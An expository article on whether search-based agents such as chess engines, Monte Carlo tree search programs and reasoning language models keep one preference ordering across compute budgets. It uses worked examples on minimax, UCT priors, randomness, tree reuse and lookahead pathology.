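# Whether a search-based agent has one preference ordering across compute budgets

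## Agents that search, and what a preference ordering is

A search-based agent is a program that chooses an action by looking ahead at what might follow from each option and scoring the results. Chess engines work this way, and so do some planning and control systems. Such a program can look further ahead when it has more time, so it can pick one move after a second and a different move after a minute in the same chess position. It is then not obvious which move the program prefers, or whether it has any preference that stays the same across both runs.

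In one game of the 2008 world championship match against Viswanathan Anand, Vladimir Kramnik captured on d4 with a knight at move 29. *Depth of Satisficing* (Regan 2015), which describes joint work with Tamal Biswas, gives the scores that the chess engine Stockfish 6 assigned to this move. Stockfish searches to depth 1, then to depth 2, and so on, and revises its scores at every depth. From depth 9 to depth 14, it scored the capture as good for Kramnik. At depth 15 it found a knight move for Anand, five moves later, that leaves him with an unstoppable pawn, and it scored the capture as an error. Stockfish would have repeated Kramnik's mistake with a limit of depth 12 but avoided it with a limit of depth 15. Computers reach depth 10 in milliseconds, so "one second" and "one minute" stand for any smaller and any larger compute budget.

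### Planner, evaluator and budget

Such an agent can be split into two parts, a planner and an evaluator. The planner looks ahead through possible actions and their consequences. The evaluator is a function that scores the situations or plans the planner reaches. Programmers built Stockfish 6's evaluator by hand, starting from values such as 1 for a pawn and 3 for a knight. In many later systems, the evaluator is a neural network that has learned from experience how to score them.

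The standard example is AlphaZero, a program trained by playing against itself (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*). Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a number that estimates the result of the game. After each game, training adjusts the network to bring the estimate closer to the actual result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win) and the move probabilities closer to those the search produced.

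AlphaZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of moves by repeated simulation and averages the results at each node. Each simulation starts from the current position and steps down the tree, favouring moves with few visits, a high probability from the neural network and a high average value. At the edge of the tree, the network scores the position, and that score is included in the averages of the moves that led there. In competitive play, the program makes the move with the most visits. In chess it searches about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for the version of Stockfish it beat.

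The evaluator network stays fixed during a search, so it would give any particular board the same score after one second as after sixty. The averages change because the planner has used the network to score a different set of boards. Silver and colleagues show the search tree for one position from a game against Stockfish at several stages, from 100 simulations to a million. The search explored moving a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero ultimately moved a pawn to d5.

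The budget is the computation allowed for one decision. Programmers count it in search depth, simulations, samples or, for language models that reason in writing before they answer, reasoning tokens (the word fragments that make up this reasoning). They can also set a time limit, which is less exact. In *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Sagers, Winands and Soemers (2024) measured 18,500 iterations in half a second and 186,500 in five seconds for a simple ten-option problem on a desktop processor. A faster machine would complete more iterations in the same time, so two one-second runs can have different budgets.

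### Interruptible programs and programs that need a deadline

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988 for a procedure that can stop at any moment and still return an answer. In *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, Zilberstein (1996) writes that signal interpretation, real-time diagnosis and mobile robot control need such procedures because computing the best answer is infeasible or not worth the cost.

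*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023), a paper on inferring people's goals from their imperfect choices, gives a more formal definition. It defines an anytime algorithm as one that produces a sequence of internal states f₁, f₂, …, fₜ. Each state follows from the one before in a constant amount of time, and any of them is enough to select an action. A single long run therefore includes the answer for every smaller budget, so a researcher can find changes of choice in one run, much as Regan read Stockfish's scores depth by depth.

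A contract algorithm needs its running time fixed before it starts. Sequential Halving, a rule that some tree searches use to divide their effort among the available moves, is an example. With K options and a total of T samples, it runs B = ⌈log₂ K⌉ rounds and spends T/B samples in each, shared equally among the remaining options. After each round it discards the worse half. With four options and 16 samples, there are two rounds. Each option gets two samples in the first round, and the two that remain get four each in the second. With 160 samples, each option gets 20 in the first round and the remaining two get 40 each in the second. If someone stops the longer run after 16 samples, all four options remain, whereas the shorter run has by then discarded three and finished.

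The more common rule, UCB1, has no such dependence. At each step it samples the option with the highest value of

average result so far + C × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of samples taken in all, n is the number taken of that option, and C is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The final total T appears nowhere in the formula, so the search can stop after any step. Sagers and colleagues also built an interruptible version of Sequential Halving, which makes many short passes over all the options in place of one long pass. Averaged over ten board games, the original tended to win more often than either interruptible method, especially at small budgets. Designers thus have a practical reason to accept a fixed deadline.

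Zilberstein and colleagues showed in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that contract algorithms can also serve as building blocks for an interruptible system. One simple way is to run the algorithm for one second, then two, then four, then eight, and return the last finished answer on interruption. This wastes some time, because an interruption just before the fifteenth second discards the unfinished eight-second run and returns the four-second answer.

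The difference between interruptible and contract programs affects how to describe a change of choice. If an interruptible program gives a different answer after a minute than after a second, it held the first answer and later replaced it. A contract program given a minute may never have held the answer it would give with one second, because it distributes its effort differently from the first step.

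Language models fall somewhere between the two. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave several open models mathematics and programming problems, cut off their reasoning at points from 10% to 90% of its full length, and forced an answer. Accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning allowed, so the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms. But after early cuts, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which made their answers up to ten times longer. Such a model can use much more computation than the intended budget.

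Commercial models offer looser control over compute. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for developers using Claude, lists five levels from "low" to "max" and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate setting puts a hard limit on total output. On several recent models, developers can change the level mid-conversation, so the same model may make decisions at different budgets within one piece of work.

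### Orderings, menus and reversals

A menu is the set of options on offer in one decision. A preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of options. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the first is at least as good as the second, the second is at least as good as the first, or both, in which case they are tied. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. An ordering generates an agent's choices if the agent always takes an option that is at least as good as everything else on the menu.

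Transitivity can fail in ordinary ways. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in coffee and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar whenever the taste is the same. That person prefers one lump to two and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one and three, and they have a sweet tooth, so they prefer three lumps to one. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of the three options can match them all.

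Completeness and transitivity are two of the four axioms from which Gustafsson derives expected utility theory, which says that an agent ranks options by the average value of a single numerical function over their possible outcomes. The other two axioms, independence and continuity, concern gambles. Arguments that capable agents will behave as maximizers of one utility function therefore assume a single preference ordering. An agent without one is usually said to be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves it with what it had at the start minus the fees.

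In textbook accounts of choice, the chosen option depends only on the menu. For an agent that searches, it can also depend on the compute budget, so we write c(M, b) for the option the agent takes from menu M at budget b. The question is whether one ordering generates c(M, b) for every menu and budget, whether the ordering has to vary with the budget, or whether at some budgets no ordering generates the agent's choices.

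A reversal is the clearest evidence against a single ordering. The agent chooses A over B at one budget and B over A at another, with the same program, evaluator and menu. Requiring the same menu excludes some cases that look similar. Jacob and colleagues depict an agent in a maze that heads for an orange star when both an orange and a blue star are within easy reach, but for the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to find, though not longer. This is not a strict reversal, because the maze changed and the budget did not. The paper explains both choices by one fixed set of rewards and a limit on how far the agent can look ahead.

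A longer search can improve a decision only by changing it, so a reversal is not in itself a defect. Stockfish's change at depth 15 is what people want from a chess engine.

Economists have a framework that fits c(M, b) closely. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, study choices that depend on a menu A and a "frame" f, a circumstance that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. One of their frames is a deadline. Each option has a fixed value and a processing time, and the decision maker takes the most valuable option among those there is time to process. Suppose one option is worth 10 and takes a minute to assess, while another is worth 6 and takes a second. The decision maker chooses the option worth 6 if the deadline is one second and the option worth 10 if it is one minute, although the value of each option is the same in both cases.

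Salant and Rubinstein call an agent with a separate ordering under each frame a "Salient Consideration" function. The deadline model is one, but their model of limited attention isn't. In the limited attention model, the agent considers options in the order they attract its attention and stops after n. Suppose x, y and z attract its attention in that order, it likes z best and x least, and n is 2. Offered all three, it chooses y because it never considers z. If x is removed, it chooses z. No ordering generates both choices, even though n stayed the same. A tree search with a fixed total budget can have a similar problem, because more options leave fewer samples for each. For example, Sequential Halving with 16 samples gives each option eight samples before the first cut when there are two options, but only two samples when there are four. So it is already a substantial assumption that the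 agent has a single ordering at each budget.

Whether a compute budget is a frame is debatable. One reason to treat it as a frame is that the options are the same after one second of search as after one minute. But a longer search often reveals facts about an option that are relevant to a rational assessment of it, as it did with Kramnik's capture.

### Four options at two budgets

In an invented example, an agent chooses among four options, A, B, C and D. At each compute budget, its search gives every option a final score between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the highest-scoring option on the menu. The example excludes the limited-attention problem by assuming that an option's score does not depend on what else is on the menu.

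| Option | Score at small budget | Rank at small budget | Score at large budget | Rank at large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 3 |
| B | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| C | 0.40 | 3 | 0.60 | 1 |
| D | 0.20 | 4 | 0.30 | 4 |

Each column of scores gives a complete and transitive ordering, as any list of numbers does. An observer who saw the agent at only one budget would find nothing wrong with its choices. But the order of A, B and C reverses between the columns, which changes the agent's choice in three of the six possible pairs. Offered only A and B, for example, it chooses A at the small budget and B at the large one, although B's score is the same at both. From the full menu, it chooses A at the small budget and C at the large one. D's score rises from 0.20 to 0.30, but this changes no choice because D scores lowest at both budgets.

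No strict ranking of A, B and C can produce the choices in both columns. An ordering that ties all three would permit every choice in the table, but it would not explain why the agent never takes B when A and C are both available. Whether the agent has one preference ordering therefore depends on how "one preference ordering" is defined.

The agent's choices can also draw on both columns. Suppose it compares A with B and B with C at the small budget, and C with A at the large one. It chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices form a circle, like the coffee drinker's preferences, even though the agent's ranking at each budget contains no circle.

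## How time, chance and memory enter a search-based choice

The scores in the four-option example were given, but a working program has to compute them. The result can depend on how long the program searches, which random numbers it draws and what earlier searches left in its memory.

### Looking further ahead with minimax

Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the division into search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, which paired it with a planning method called minimax. Minimax assumes that the agent will always choose the continuation that is best for it and that the opponent will always choose the one that is worst for the agent. The program follows every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, which chess programmers count in plies (one ply is one move by one player), and the evaluator scores the final positions. The program then works backwards, giving each earlier position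 the highest score among the positions one move later if it is the agent's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's.

Suppose the agent has two moves, L and R. At depth 1, the evaluator scores the position after L at 0.60 and the position after R at 0.50, so the agent plays L. At depth 2, the agent also considers the opponent's replies, which score 0.70 and 0.30 after L, and 0.50 and 0.45 after R. The opponent would pick the reply with the lower score, so L is worth 0.30 and R is worth 0.45, and the agent plays R. At depth 3, the agent's best answers to the two replies score 0.75 and 0.65 after L, and 0.55 and 0.50 after R. The opponent would again pick the lower-scoring reply, so L is worth 0.65 and R is worth 0.50, and the agent plays L.

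The evaluator stays fixed here, as it does in AlphaZero. But each extra ply replaces the scores of one layer of positions with scores computed from the layer below, and the two sets of scores may differ.

In the 1990s, researchers measured how often chess programs find a new best move when they search deeper. Hyatt and Newborn ran unusually deep searches with the program Crafty in 1997, and Heinz (1998) repeated their experiment with his own program, DarkThought. DarkThought searched 343 positions to a depth of 14 plies and recorded its best move after every ply. Both programs still found a new best move in 16% of searches, on average, with each extra ply between 11 and 14. DarkThought's rate fell to 13.7% at ply 14, but the two experiments together showed no clear downward trend.

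If changes at successive plies were independent, a rate of 16% would mean that about half of all searches change their best move at least once in those four plies. The true share is probably lower, because some positions produce many of the changes. As Heinz's *Experimental Results* (1999) explains, several good moves often have nearly equal scores, and the program alternates between them at odd and even depths, as in the example of L and R. Heinz also found that only 30% to 50% of the new best moves were "fresh", meaning that the program had not ranked them first at any smaller depth. In the other cases, the program went back to a move it had already ranked first and then dropped.

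The rate of best-move changes also depends on the stage of the game. In openings, Crafty still changed its best move about 20% of the time at ply 14, according to Heinz's *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* (1999). In late middlegames and endgames, both programs became noticeably more stable from ply 9 onwards, according to the companion page, *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*. Steenhuisen (2005) later ran Crafty to 20 plies and found the downward trend that Heinz could not establish. The chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth, and falls faster near the end of the game. All these figures come from programs of that period, and a switch between two nearly equal moves counts the same as the discovery of a blunder.

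### Averages and visit counts in Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax tries every move because a harmless-looking one can lead to a strong attack. Plaat, a games researcher used to this principle, describes how Monte Carlo tree search departed from it in 2006 by sampling moves and deliberately missing some. Monte Carlo tree search also averages scores, whereas minimax takes the highest or lowest.

The best-known version is UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. It uses the UCB1 formula at every node of the tree to choose the move with the highest sum of average result and exploration bonus. Each simulation otherwise works as in AlphaZero, except that the score at the edge of the tree can come from handwritten rules or random playouts of the rest of the game instead of a neural network (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo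 Tree Search*). If a node has n visits and an average of Q, and the new score is R, the new average is (nQ + R)/(n + 1).

Averaging makes the search slow to react. If a move has 99 visits with an average of 0.60, and the next visit reaches a crushing reply that scores 0, the average drops only to 0.594. Minimax would lower the move's score to 0 at once, but UCT has to visit the reply many more times before the average falls much.

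AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, also uses a neural network's move probabilities to guide selection. In its search, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, each step down the tree takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the move's average score, n(a) is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to all moves at that node, and c is a constant. P(a) is the probability the network gives the move, called the prior because it is available before the search has tried the move.

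When the budget runs out, the program must choose one move from its search tree. *Analysis of the Impact of Randomization of Search-Control Parameters* (Sironi and Winands, 2021) gives two common rules for this, playing the move with the most visits or playing the move with the highest average. The rules choose differently if, for example, one move has 600 visits averaging 0.52 and another has 200 visits averaging 0.55. A longer search would tend to remove the disagreement, since selection sends more visits to moves with higher averages, but the visit counts take time to catch up.

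### The pull of the learned prior

Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues worked out what the visit counts are catching up with. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), they show that the shares of visits in an AlphaZero-style search approximate the solution of an optimization problem. If y(a) is the share of visits that goes to move a, and there are K moves, the search approximately maximizes

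Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(P, y), where λ = c√N / (K + N).

The first term is the average score under the shares y. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, y), which is zero when the shares equal the network's probabilities and grows as they move apart. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty, and therefore how strongly the prior influences the visits. For large N, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so running four times as many simulations roughly halves it.

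The search always visits the move to which the selection formula gives the highest value. Each visit reduces that move's exploration bonus, so the moves' values tend to level out. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the exact solution of the problem as the set of shares that makes these values equal.

This pull can produce a reversal by itself. Suppose the network gives move A a prior of 0.9 and move B a prior of 0.1. The search finds an average score of 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, and for simplicity, we assume these averages stay the same however long it runs. With c = 1, the solution is as follows.

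| Simulations | λ | A's share of visits | B's share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 68% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 27% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 9% | 91% |

A program that plays the most visited move plays A with 100 simulations and B with 1,000, switching at about 250. The extra simulations between those budgets add no new information about either move, and B has the higher average throughout. A program that plays the move with the highest average would choose B every time.

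Grill and colleagues give three reasons why visit counts are a poor guide when simulations are few. A newly discovered strong line needs many more visits before the counts reflect it. The shares are also coarse, because ten simulations can only be split into tenths. And a move with a low prior may need a large budget to get even one visit. They built a variant of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution instead of the counts. Across the simulation budgets they compared, the variant performed consistently well, while the original's performance depended heavily on the budget. The variant is still subject to the pull because the exact solution contains the same λ, so it would still shift from A to B in the example above.

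### How long convergence can take

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT, which has no learned prior, eventually finds the best action. Their theorem covers decision problems with a fixed number of steps D, the same number of actions at every step, and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It also requires an exploration bonus D times as large as the one in UCB1. Under these conditions, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero at least as fast as some negative power of the number of simulations.

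The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. At the last step, each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, so the usual analysis of UCB1 applies. One level up, the rewards drift over time because the search below is still shifting its visits from worse actions to better ones. Kocsis and Szepesvári show that this drift shrinks fast enough for the same analysis to apply there, and so on up to the root. The argument relies on UCB1 continuing to sample every action, at least ρ log n times in n trials, where ρ is a positive constant.

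Polynomial convergence can still be very slow. The exponent in the bound is (ρ/2) × (Δ/36)², where Δ is the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. With a gap of 0.1, the exponent is about 0.000004 × ρ, so the bound hardly shrinks over any practical range of budgets.

UCT did much better than this bound in their experiments, which used random game trees where every move carries a number and the sign of the sum decides the winner. Some trees had two moves per turn and a depth of 20, and others had eight moves per turn and a depth of 8. On both kinds, UCT settled on the correct move after evaluating about as many final positions as alpha-beta, an efficient form of minimax that skips lines that cannot affect the result. These results were averaged over 200 trees, with 200 runs per tree.

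But UCT really is that slow on some trees. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs one in which the agent can stop or continue at each of D steps. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, stopping at the second gives (D − 2)/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing to the end gives 1. With 20 steps, stopping at once gives 0.95 and stopping later gives 0.90, 0.85 and so on, so stopping at once looks best in the early samples. UCT runs nearly all its simulations on that branch.

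The number of simulations UCT needs before it first reaches the reward of 1 grows like a tower of D − 1 nested exponentials. Coquelin and Munos also analyse a variant with a larger exploration bonus, which needs fewer simulations but still more than 10^156,837 with 20 steps. On this tree, UCT makes the same wrong choice at every budget a computer could ever have, even though the theorem guarantees that the choice will eventually reverse.

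The theorem's failure probability covers only the choice of the best action, but a preference ordering also ranks the other actions. The expected number of times UCT samples each inferior action grows only with the logarithm of the total number of samples, so the order among these actions can take far longer to settle than the choice of the best one.

"Best" here also means best according to the rewards at the ends of the tree. If a learned evaluator supplies those rewards, a long search converges on the move its scores favor, even if the scores are wrong. More search doesn't always help before convergence, either. Nguyen and Ramanujan describe games in which UCT makes worse decisions as it searches more.

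### A cycle at one fixed budget

Fixing the budget rules out reversals between budgets, but the agent's choices may still not fit one ordering. They will fit one if each option's score depends only on the option and the budget, as in the four-option example. Minimax with a fixed depth meets this condition because a move's score depends only on the positions that can follow it.

A search that divides a fixed total of simulations among its options, as Sequential Halving does, may not have a consistent preference ordering. Suppose a simplified search has 30 simulations per decision and divides them in proportion to prior weights of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. A scores 0.60 after 20 visits but 0.40 after 24, B scores 0.50 after 10 visits and 0.55 after 20, and C always scores 0.50. If the search is offered two options at a time and picks the one with the higher score, it chooses A over B (0.60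 to 0.50), B over C (0.55 to 0.50) and C over A (0.50 to 0.40).

| Menu | Visits | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 20, B 10 | A 0.60, B 0.50 | A |
| B and C | B 20, C 10 | B 0.55, C 0.50 | B |
| A and C | A 24, C 6 | A 0.40, C 0.50 | C |

The agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The earlier cycle required two budgets, but here every decision uses 30 simulations. This cycle occurs because C has a smaller weight than B, so A gets four more visits when compared with C than with B, and the extra visits lower A's score.

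A drop from 0.60 to 0.40 in four visits is steep for an average, but it is possible on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1. The four new scores would have to average −0.6, which could happen if the opponent has a strong reply that the search first reaches on the 21st visit. Such sharp drops at just the wrong moment are probably uncommon. But the underlying dependence on the menu is common, because AlphaGo Zero's selection formula also divides visits according to the priors and averages of all available moves.

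The cycle would disappear if the program gave every option the same number of visits on every menu. With 20 visits each, the scores are 0.60 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.50 for C, so A beats B and C, and B beats C. The total number of simulations would grow with the size of the menu, from 40 for two options to 60 for three. So whether an agent has an ordering "at a fixed budget" can depend on whether the budget is fixed per option or for the whole decision.

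### Rollouts, noise and sampled moves

In all the examples so far, a second run with the same menu and budget would give the same choice. Many programs use random numbers, so their choice can change from run to run.

The oldest use is the rollout, a simulated continuation in which both sides usually play at random until the game ends. The share of rollouts that end in a win serves as an estimate of how good the starting position is. Suppose rollouts after option A win 55% of the time in the long run and rollouts after option B win 50%. With 100 rollouts each, the difference between the two observed win rates has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of

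√(0.55 × 0.45/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) ≈ 0.071.

The noise is therefore larger than the difference between A and B, and the program ranks A above B only about 76% of the time. With 1,000 rollouts each, the standard deviation falls to 0.022, and the program ranks them correctly about 99% of the time.

Two runs with 100 rollouts per option would make different choices about 36% of the time. This is not a reversal, because the budget is the same, but it makes real reversals harder to identify. Someone who runs the program once with 100 rollouts per option and once with 1,000 will see two different choices about a quarter of the time, although A is the more frequent choice at both budgets. To establish a reversal in such a program, a researcher has to run it many times at each budget and show that the more frequent choice changes.

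AlphaGo Zero doesn't use rollouts, but Silver and colleagues describe several other ways chance enters its search. For example, before the network scores a position, the program randomly rotates or reflects the board into one of eight orientations. All eight are equivalent in Go, but they are different inputs to the network, which may score them slightly differently.

Another source of chance is the noise that the program adds to the priors at the root during self-play, so that it sometimes explores moves the network rates poorly. The prior of each move becomes 0.75 times the network's probability plus 0.25 times a random share. The shares add up to 1 and come from a Dirichlet distribution. A small value of its parameter α puts most of the noise on a few moves. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.02 and the move gets 80% of the noise, its prior rises to 0.215. If it gets none,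 the prior falls to 0.015. The selection formula multiplies the exploration bonus by this prior, so the same move can get a bonus about 14 times as large in one search as in another.

Weiner, Montañez and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero*, point out that α was the only search setting AlphaZero's designers changed from game to game. The designers used 0.30 for chess, which has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, 0.15 for shogi, which has about 80, and 0.03 for Go, which has about 250. Weiner and colleagues then trained AlphaZero agents to play Connect 4, with ten networks for each of ten values of α. Agents with a well-chosen α won about 45% of their games against the others, compared with 32% for those whose noise was almost perfectly even. Because the noise also affected the games from which the networks learned, this difference doesn't measure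 how often noise changes a particular move.

Chance can also enter after the search. AlphaGo Zero can draw its move at random, with probability proportional to n(a)^(1/τ), where n(a) is the number of visits to move a and τ is the temperature. If A has 60% of the visits and B has 40%, the program plays A 60% of the time at τ = 1 and 69% of the time at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, it plays A almost always. At τ = 1, two runs that built identical trees would still choose different moves 48% of the time.

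Parallel search is harder to control. AlphaGo Zero runs many simulations at once on separate threads. While one thread explores a line, the program temporarily counts that line as a loss, which steers the other threads elsewhere. The tree then depends on the order in which the threads finish, which can vary with small differences in hardware timing. Starting the random-number generator from the same seed can make rollouts, noise and sampled moves repeatable, but it does not fix the order of the threads.

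Some designers add randomness because it improves play. Sironi and Winands tested this on 14 board games and similar abstract games by drawing the search settings at random before each simulation. In some games this worked better than fixed settings tuned in advance, especially in games where a player wins by lining up pieces and has many ways to do so. In games with few winning paths and many losing ones, tuning the settings during play worked better.

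For an agent of this kind, c(M, b) is a probability for each option on the menu rather than a single option, so an ordering can at most describe which options the agent chooses more often.

### What earlier searches leave behind

Most games and tasks require a series of decisions, and much of the work on one decision is relevant to the next. AlphaGo Zero therefore keeps part of its search tree between moves, a technique called tree reuse. After a move, the node for the new position becomes the root of the next search. The program keeps everything below that node, including visit counts and averages, and discards the rest. *Geometry-Aware MCTS for Extremal Problems in Combinatorial Geometry* (2026) uses the same technique on mathematical problems and describes it as a "warm start" that lets the search go deeper immediately.

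The inherited numbers can decide the next choice. Suppose an option starts with 60 inherited visits that average 0.55, and the new search adds 40 visits that average 0.40. Its overall average is

(60 × 0.55 + 40 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.49.

A rival option has no inherited visits and averages 0.45 over 60 new ones. The first option wins under both common rules because it has a higher average and more visits, 100 against 60. Without its inherited visits, it would have 40 visits averaging 0.40, and the rival would win under both rules. For simplicity, this comparison holds the new visits fixed, but in a real search the inherited averages would also affect where the new visits go.

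Older visits often reflect a shallower view of an option than newer ones, because the search made them when the option was near the edge of the tree. A program that inherits these visits gives weight to that shallower view. What the program inherits also depends on how the game reached the current position. If the opponent played the expected reply, the search has usually explored that branch heavily and passes on a large tree. If the same position arises after a surprising move, the program may inherit almost nothing. The program can therefore choose differently in the same position, even with the same number of new simulations.

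Both decisions have the same budget for the current search, although one could count the inherited visits as extra computation and say that the budgets differ. Even so, the inherited visits are not distributed as a fresh search would distribute them, because they come from an earlier search that was comparing different moves from a different position.

Some programs reduce the influence of old results. *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (2024) deals with games that involve chance, where a node can stand for several possible situations. Only one of them occurs, so some of the stored results no longer apply. Its program multiplies all inherited scores and visit counts by a factor γ between 0 and 1 before the next search. In the example above, the first option keeps the higher average as long as γ is more than one third. Setting γ to zero erases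 the scores and counts but keeps the nodes, so the new search still starts from a tree shaped by the old search.

Memory can also connect branches within a single search. In chess, moving the king's pawn and then the king's knight often leads to the same position as moving the knight first. Many programs recognize such positions and store one result for both routes. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero kept a table for this purpose.

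Czech, Korus and Kersting (2021), in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, show how this can create inconsistencies. In one of their illustrations, the search has reached a position 42 times by one route, with an average value of 0.4, and seven times by another, with an average of 0.2. A simple program would give the same position two different values, because each average includes only the visits made by that route. The value of a move then depends partly on the order in which the search happened to explore the other moves. Czech and colleagues store a shared estimate for the position alongside the separate averages. When an average differs from the shared estimate by more than a small threshold, such as 0.01, their program uses the next visit to correct that average.

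Sharing results in this way assumes that the route to a position does not matter, but for some evaluators it does. AlphaGo Zero's network receives the current stones and those at each of the seven previous steps, so two games that reach the same arrangement of stones by different routes give it different inputs, and it may return different scores and priors. Czech and colleagues note that a network with such inputs can violate their assumption, although they found this caused no major problem in chess.

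In Go, there is a good reason to include the history in the network's input, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position and so the legal moves can depend on how the stones got there. But the network receives the history in every position, including those where no repetition is possible and the history doesn't affect what either player can do. If the program's choice in those positions changes with the history, neither the legal moves nor the compute budget explains the change.

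## When more search makes choices worse

On some problems, a longer search leads an agent to worse decisions. So when an agent picks A after a short search and B after a long one, B is not necessarily its real preference, and A is not necessarily a mistake. If long searches always corrected short ones, the agent would have one preference ordering, and short searches would only approximate it. Stockfish's late rejection of Kramnik's capture fits that pattern, but the pattern doesn't hold for every problem.

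### Lookahead pathology in minimax

Until about 1980, researchers almost universally believed that looking further ahead improves a decision. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, described an infinite class of game trees in which deeper search makes decisions more and more random, and Beal reached a similar result the same year. Both found that minimax can amplify the evaluator's errors (*Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding*, 2006). The effect became known as lookahead pathology.

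A small calculation shows how errors can grow with search depth. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the agent and offers two moves, a player who can win always has exactly one winning move, and the evaluator misjudges a random 10% of positions. With one ply of search and the agent to move, minimax mistakes a lost position for a won one if the evaluator misjudges either of the two positions that follow, which happens 19% of the time. It mistakes a won position for a lost one only if the evaluator misjudges the position after the winning move and correctly judges the other, which happens 9% of the time. With two plies, starting from the opponent's move, the error rate is about 17% for won and lost positions alike. With four plies it is about 27%, so the program would do better to use the evaluator's direct score, which is wrong 10% of the time.

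The opposite happens if both moves from a position usually lead to the same result. In the extreme case where they always do, two plies of search cut the error rate from 10% to between 2% and 4%. A player in a winning position then has two winning moves, so the search misses the win only if the evaluator misjudges both.

In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) found that deeper search could worsen choices in a game Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, the first player with vertical cuts and the second with horizontal ones. The player who moves last wins if the one remaining square holds a one. The natural evaluator counts the ones still on the board, and it becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game. Deeper search tended to help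 with seven or fewer moves left. As games got longer than that, it more often lowered the chance of a correct move, unless the search came within a move of the end.

In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought together later explanations of why chess programs seemed to escape this problem. They found pathology strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between the values of nearby positions, and an evaluator that returns only a few distinct scores. With so few scores, many moves tie and the program has to pick among them at random. Similarity is low in Pearl's game because the squares are independent. It is higher in chess, where a player who is a rook ahead will usually still be ahead after most moves.

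The same paper found pathology in two chess endgames, in the African board game kalah and in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. In *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue that any game both players can win should contain some sections where deeper search leads to worse choices. They modified minimax to recognize such sections and stop searching early there. According to *Thinking Too Much*, the pathology is a practical problem in route-finding, not just a feature of theoretical models.

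### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

The results for minimax don't automatically apply to Monte Carlo tree search, because it averages scores. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT on an artificial game they call a critical win-loss game. Every position is a win for one player or the other. A player in a lost position has only losing moves. A player in a won position has at least one winning move, and each other move loses with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0 every move from a won position keeps the win, and at γ = 1 only one does.

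The researchers wanted an evaluator with realistic errors, so they scored about 100,000 chess positions with Stockfish 13 without lookahead, then used a 20-ply search to sort the positions into wins and losses. When UCT reached a won position in the artificial game, it received a random score from the distribution for won chess positions, and likewise for lost ones.

Each game was 50 plies deep, which kept most of the search away from the end of the game. The researchers generated 500 games for each combination of critical rate, number of moves per position, evaluator and exploration constant. They ran UCT on each game with budgets of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes. Their main measure was the pathology index, which is the share of correct first moves at a given budget divided by the share at 10 nodes. An index below 1 means that UCT chose correctly less often with the larger budget.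 For example, if UCT were right in 80% of games with 10 nodes and 60% with 100,000, the index would be 0.75.

At a critical rate of 1, UCT became worse with more search in every setting. This also held in games 200 and 2,000 plies deep and with an evaluator modelled on Othello. At 0.9 the effect depended on the other settings, and was clearest with many moves per position and a large exploration constant. At 0.5 there was almost no effect. Minimax also became worse with more search in the same games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. On Pearl's game, UCT showed little or no decline, but the researchers could test only small versions of it.

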